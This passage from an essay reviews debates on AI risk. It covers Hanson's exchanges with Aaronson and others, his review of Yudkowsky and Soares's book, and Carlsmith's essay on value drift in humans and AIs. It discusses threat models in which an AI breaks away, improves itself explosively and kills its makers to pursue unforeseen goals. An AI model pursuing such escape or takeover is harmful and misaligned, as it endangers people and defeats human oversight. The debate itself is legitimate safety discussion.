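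Hanson again said he would rather rely on law than on affection. Aaronson objected that a Jewish family considering a move back to Europe in the 1930s would have been wise to look at a country's culture even if its laws seemed acceptable, because laws and culture change together. He also doubted that law would restrain AIs as it restrains companies, which have human directors whom others can blame. Hanson replied that the law lets courts hold directors responsible and could let them do the same with AIs. Aaronson remained sceptical, and said this might be their clearest disagreement.

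Hanson and Aaronson were closer on sudden takeover. Both thought that AIs kept in close contact with their builders and customers would probably lead to a reasonable future. They also agreed that even a few percent chance of an AI breaking away and improving itself explosively was enough to justify work on the problem. Frank Lantz, who wrote up the conversations, suggested that people who fear AI are worried about "rocks in front of our canoe, not distant shores". This seems to be the strongest reason for treating AI differently. Someone unsure whether machines in the far future would be worse than humans in the far future can still want to avoid being killed by machines in the next few decades.

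In his Quillette essay, Hanson dismissed that danger partly because he thought AIs were at least decades away from being able to replace people at most jobs. That forecast looks much less likely to be right than it did in 2023.

### The argument with Yudkowsky and Soares

*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that training a mind tells you little about what it will want in new conditions. Nobody who knew only how humans evolved would have predicted ice cream or contraception. They conclude that an AI that becomes far more powerful than its makers will want something the makers did not foresee, and will kill them to get it. They also argue that happy minds are rare among possible minds, so the AI is unlikely to be happy or to create anyone who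 is.

Hanson objected that this argument would condemn any descendants who change much, whether or not they are machines. If training or selection makes later wants unpredictable, and most unpredictable wants are deadly and joyless, then all such descendants will be murderous and miserable. He argued that however readers divide future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", the argument implies that "they" will kill "us" and that nobody should allow "them" to exist.

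Some people told him that AIs would change faster than humans or that human desires are less pliable. He answered that cultural change should also be fast and that culture makes humans quite pliable. He also doubted three of the book's claims as he understood them. He thought that joy was likely to be common, that a mind's training is probably some evidence of what it will want later, and that people might have a long time to observe AIs and reward good behaviour instead of a single early chance.

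One of the book's authors seems to have replied in the comments under *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, comparing minds to car engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, but knowledgeable engineers can still improve an engine's design, while random changes to the blueprint will break it. Likewise, the reply argued, fun will survive if beings who love fun deliberately create others who love it. Hanson answered that the book doesn't discuss such knowledgeable changes, and asked whether they are easier to make in human descendants than in AIs. The exchange appears to have ended there.

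A plausible answer is that human parents don't need to understand how minds work, because they copy a working design with slight variations. Their children laugh even if the parents don't know how laughter works. The makers of an AI, by contrast, are building a new design. But this answer covers only ordinary reproduction. The author's reply implies that people who altered their own minds without enough knowledge would break them too, so the author concedes much of Hanson's argument about humans.

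### Whether anyone can predict what training produces

Several readers thought Hanson had attacked an exaggerated version of the book's claim, since Yudkowsky and Soares need only say that nobody can reliably predict the details of an AI's values. Hanson answered that people who could predict the broad features of an AI's values could build AIs with broad features they liked. Whether that would be enough depends on whether the details matter. Yudkowsky has long argued that value is "fragile", and that losing a single part of it, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Without boredom, people might replay one perfect experience forever.

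When someone reposted Hanson's review on the EA Forum in January 2026, two readers discussed its example of ice cream. Falk Lieder thought the human taste for it was predictable after all. An animal with limited brainpower needs quick ways to detect useful things, such as a taste for sugar and fat. These detectors check only a few features and evolved to tell apart the things that its ancestors met, so a new food with the same features will set them off. Lieder suggested that developers could use similar reasoning to predict many of an AI's failures and prevent them, or keep the AI away from situations where it is likely to fail. Erich Grunewald replied that this works for ice cream but not for poetry, chess or monasteries, which matter a great deal in human life and which nobody could have predicted from natural selection. Developers might therefore be able to predict from the theory that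 something will go wrong, but not what it will be.

The same discussion included a passage from Maarten Boudry's *The Selfish Machine*, which compares AIs to dogs. Dogs evolved to be friendly because breeders chose which ones had puppies and selected against aggression. An animal is domesticated as long as humans control its reproduction, and by that test today's AIs are domesticated. This supports Hanson's expectation that early AIs will suit us. But his argument also requires AIs to pass on our values when they design their successors, and humans might lose control over AI reproduction at that point.

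Experiments can settle part of this. Developers can train a model to behave well in one kind of situation and then test it in very different ones. If the good behaviour carries over, that is some evidence that training affects what a mind will want later, as Hanson thinks. If it doesn't, his hope that pressure to act human will be enough looks weaker. But such experiments cover only models that people still test and correct. They provide almost no evidence about what AIs would value after many generations of redesigning themselves, or whether humans would do better over the same period.

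### If Hanson is right about humans

In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith examined Hanson's claims that AIs will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people hope. He thought Hanson had not argued enough for the claim about AIs. An AI can fit into the human economy without having human values, and laws that protect people may stop working once AIs have most of the armed force. Carlsmith found the claim about humans more interesting. He suspected that Hanson overestimates how much the ancient Greeks would dislike our values after thinking carefully about them, but he was willing to suppose that Hanson is right.

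Suppose human values would drift even without AI until our descendants cared only about making paperclips, and filled the universe with something worthless to us. Hanson expects people who see this to become calmer about AI. Carlsmith drew the opposite conclusion, that anyone who wants the future to be good would have a reason to exert more control over human values as well as AI. The drift in human values would be a second problem, and it would not make the problem with AI less serious.

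Hanson often describes such control as brainwashing or lobotomy. Carlsmith thought this confused changing a person with influencing which people come to exist. He imagined a boulder rolling towards a button that would create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If someone diverts the boulder to a button that creates Bill, who has ordinary moral principles, they have not altered Sally's mind, because she never existed. Carlsmith acknowledged that brainwashing is a more serious worry with current AI training, since developers alter a system that already exists. He also said that people could guide future values without fixing today's values in detail, by leaving room for changes they would approve of on reflection.

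Carlsmith was uncomfortable with the conclusion. Controlling the values of future people still seemed to him a little too much like playing God, and he thought those who want to align AIs should feel the same discomfort about controlling AIs. His argument shows that Hanson's comparison can't by itself justify doing less about AI. How much control to exert over either kind of descendant depends on the dangers involved, which Carlsmith's essay doesn't weigh.

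Even Hanson does not accept every possible descendant. Mowshowitz asked him how bad the future would have to be for him to wish that nobody had built AI. Hanson said it would have to be worse than one in which humanity survived for some number of years and then died out. He finds such judgements very hard. But he said he would be disappointed if AIs filled the universe with something uniform, because the universe already looks uniform to him and he hopes for something more complex. He thought the paperclip example was a cartoonish extreme that no realistic evolutionary process would produce.

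In his 2025 review, Hanson treats it as absurd to conclude that all changed descendants are a threat, but he doesn't answer Carlsmith, because he doesn't discuss people who might accept a milder version of that conclusion. By then he had himself become alarmed about human culture. Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* introduces an interview in which he presents AIs as our descendants and cultural evolution as perhaps humanity's biggest existential challenge. Like Carlsmith, he had come to think that human drift deserves more concern, but he feared that drift would make people less adaptive, whereas Carlsmith was asking whether the results would be good.

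Grace asked Hanson whether people could at least delay the change to gain more control over what comes next. He thought a delay was unlikely to make a difference in the long run, and repeated his fear of a civilization that never leaves the solar system. One person who discussed his argument online replied that about a billion years are available, so spending more than ten of them on learning to judge new values would sacrifice very little, provided that the delay eventually ended.
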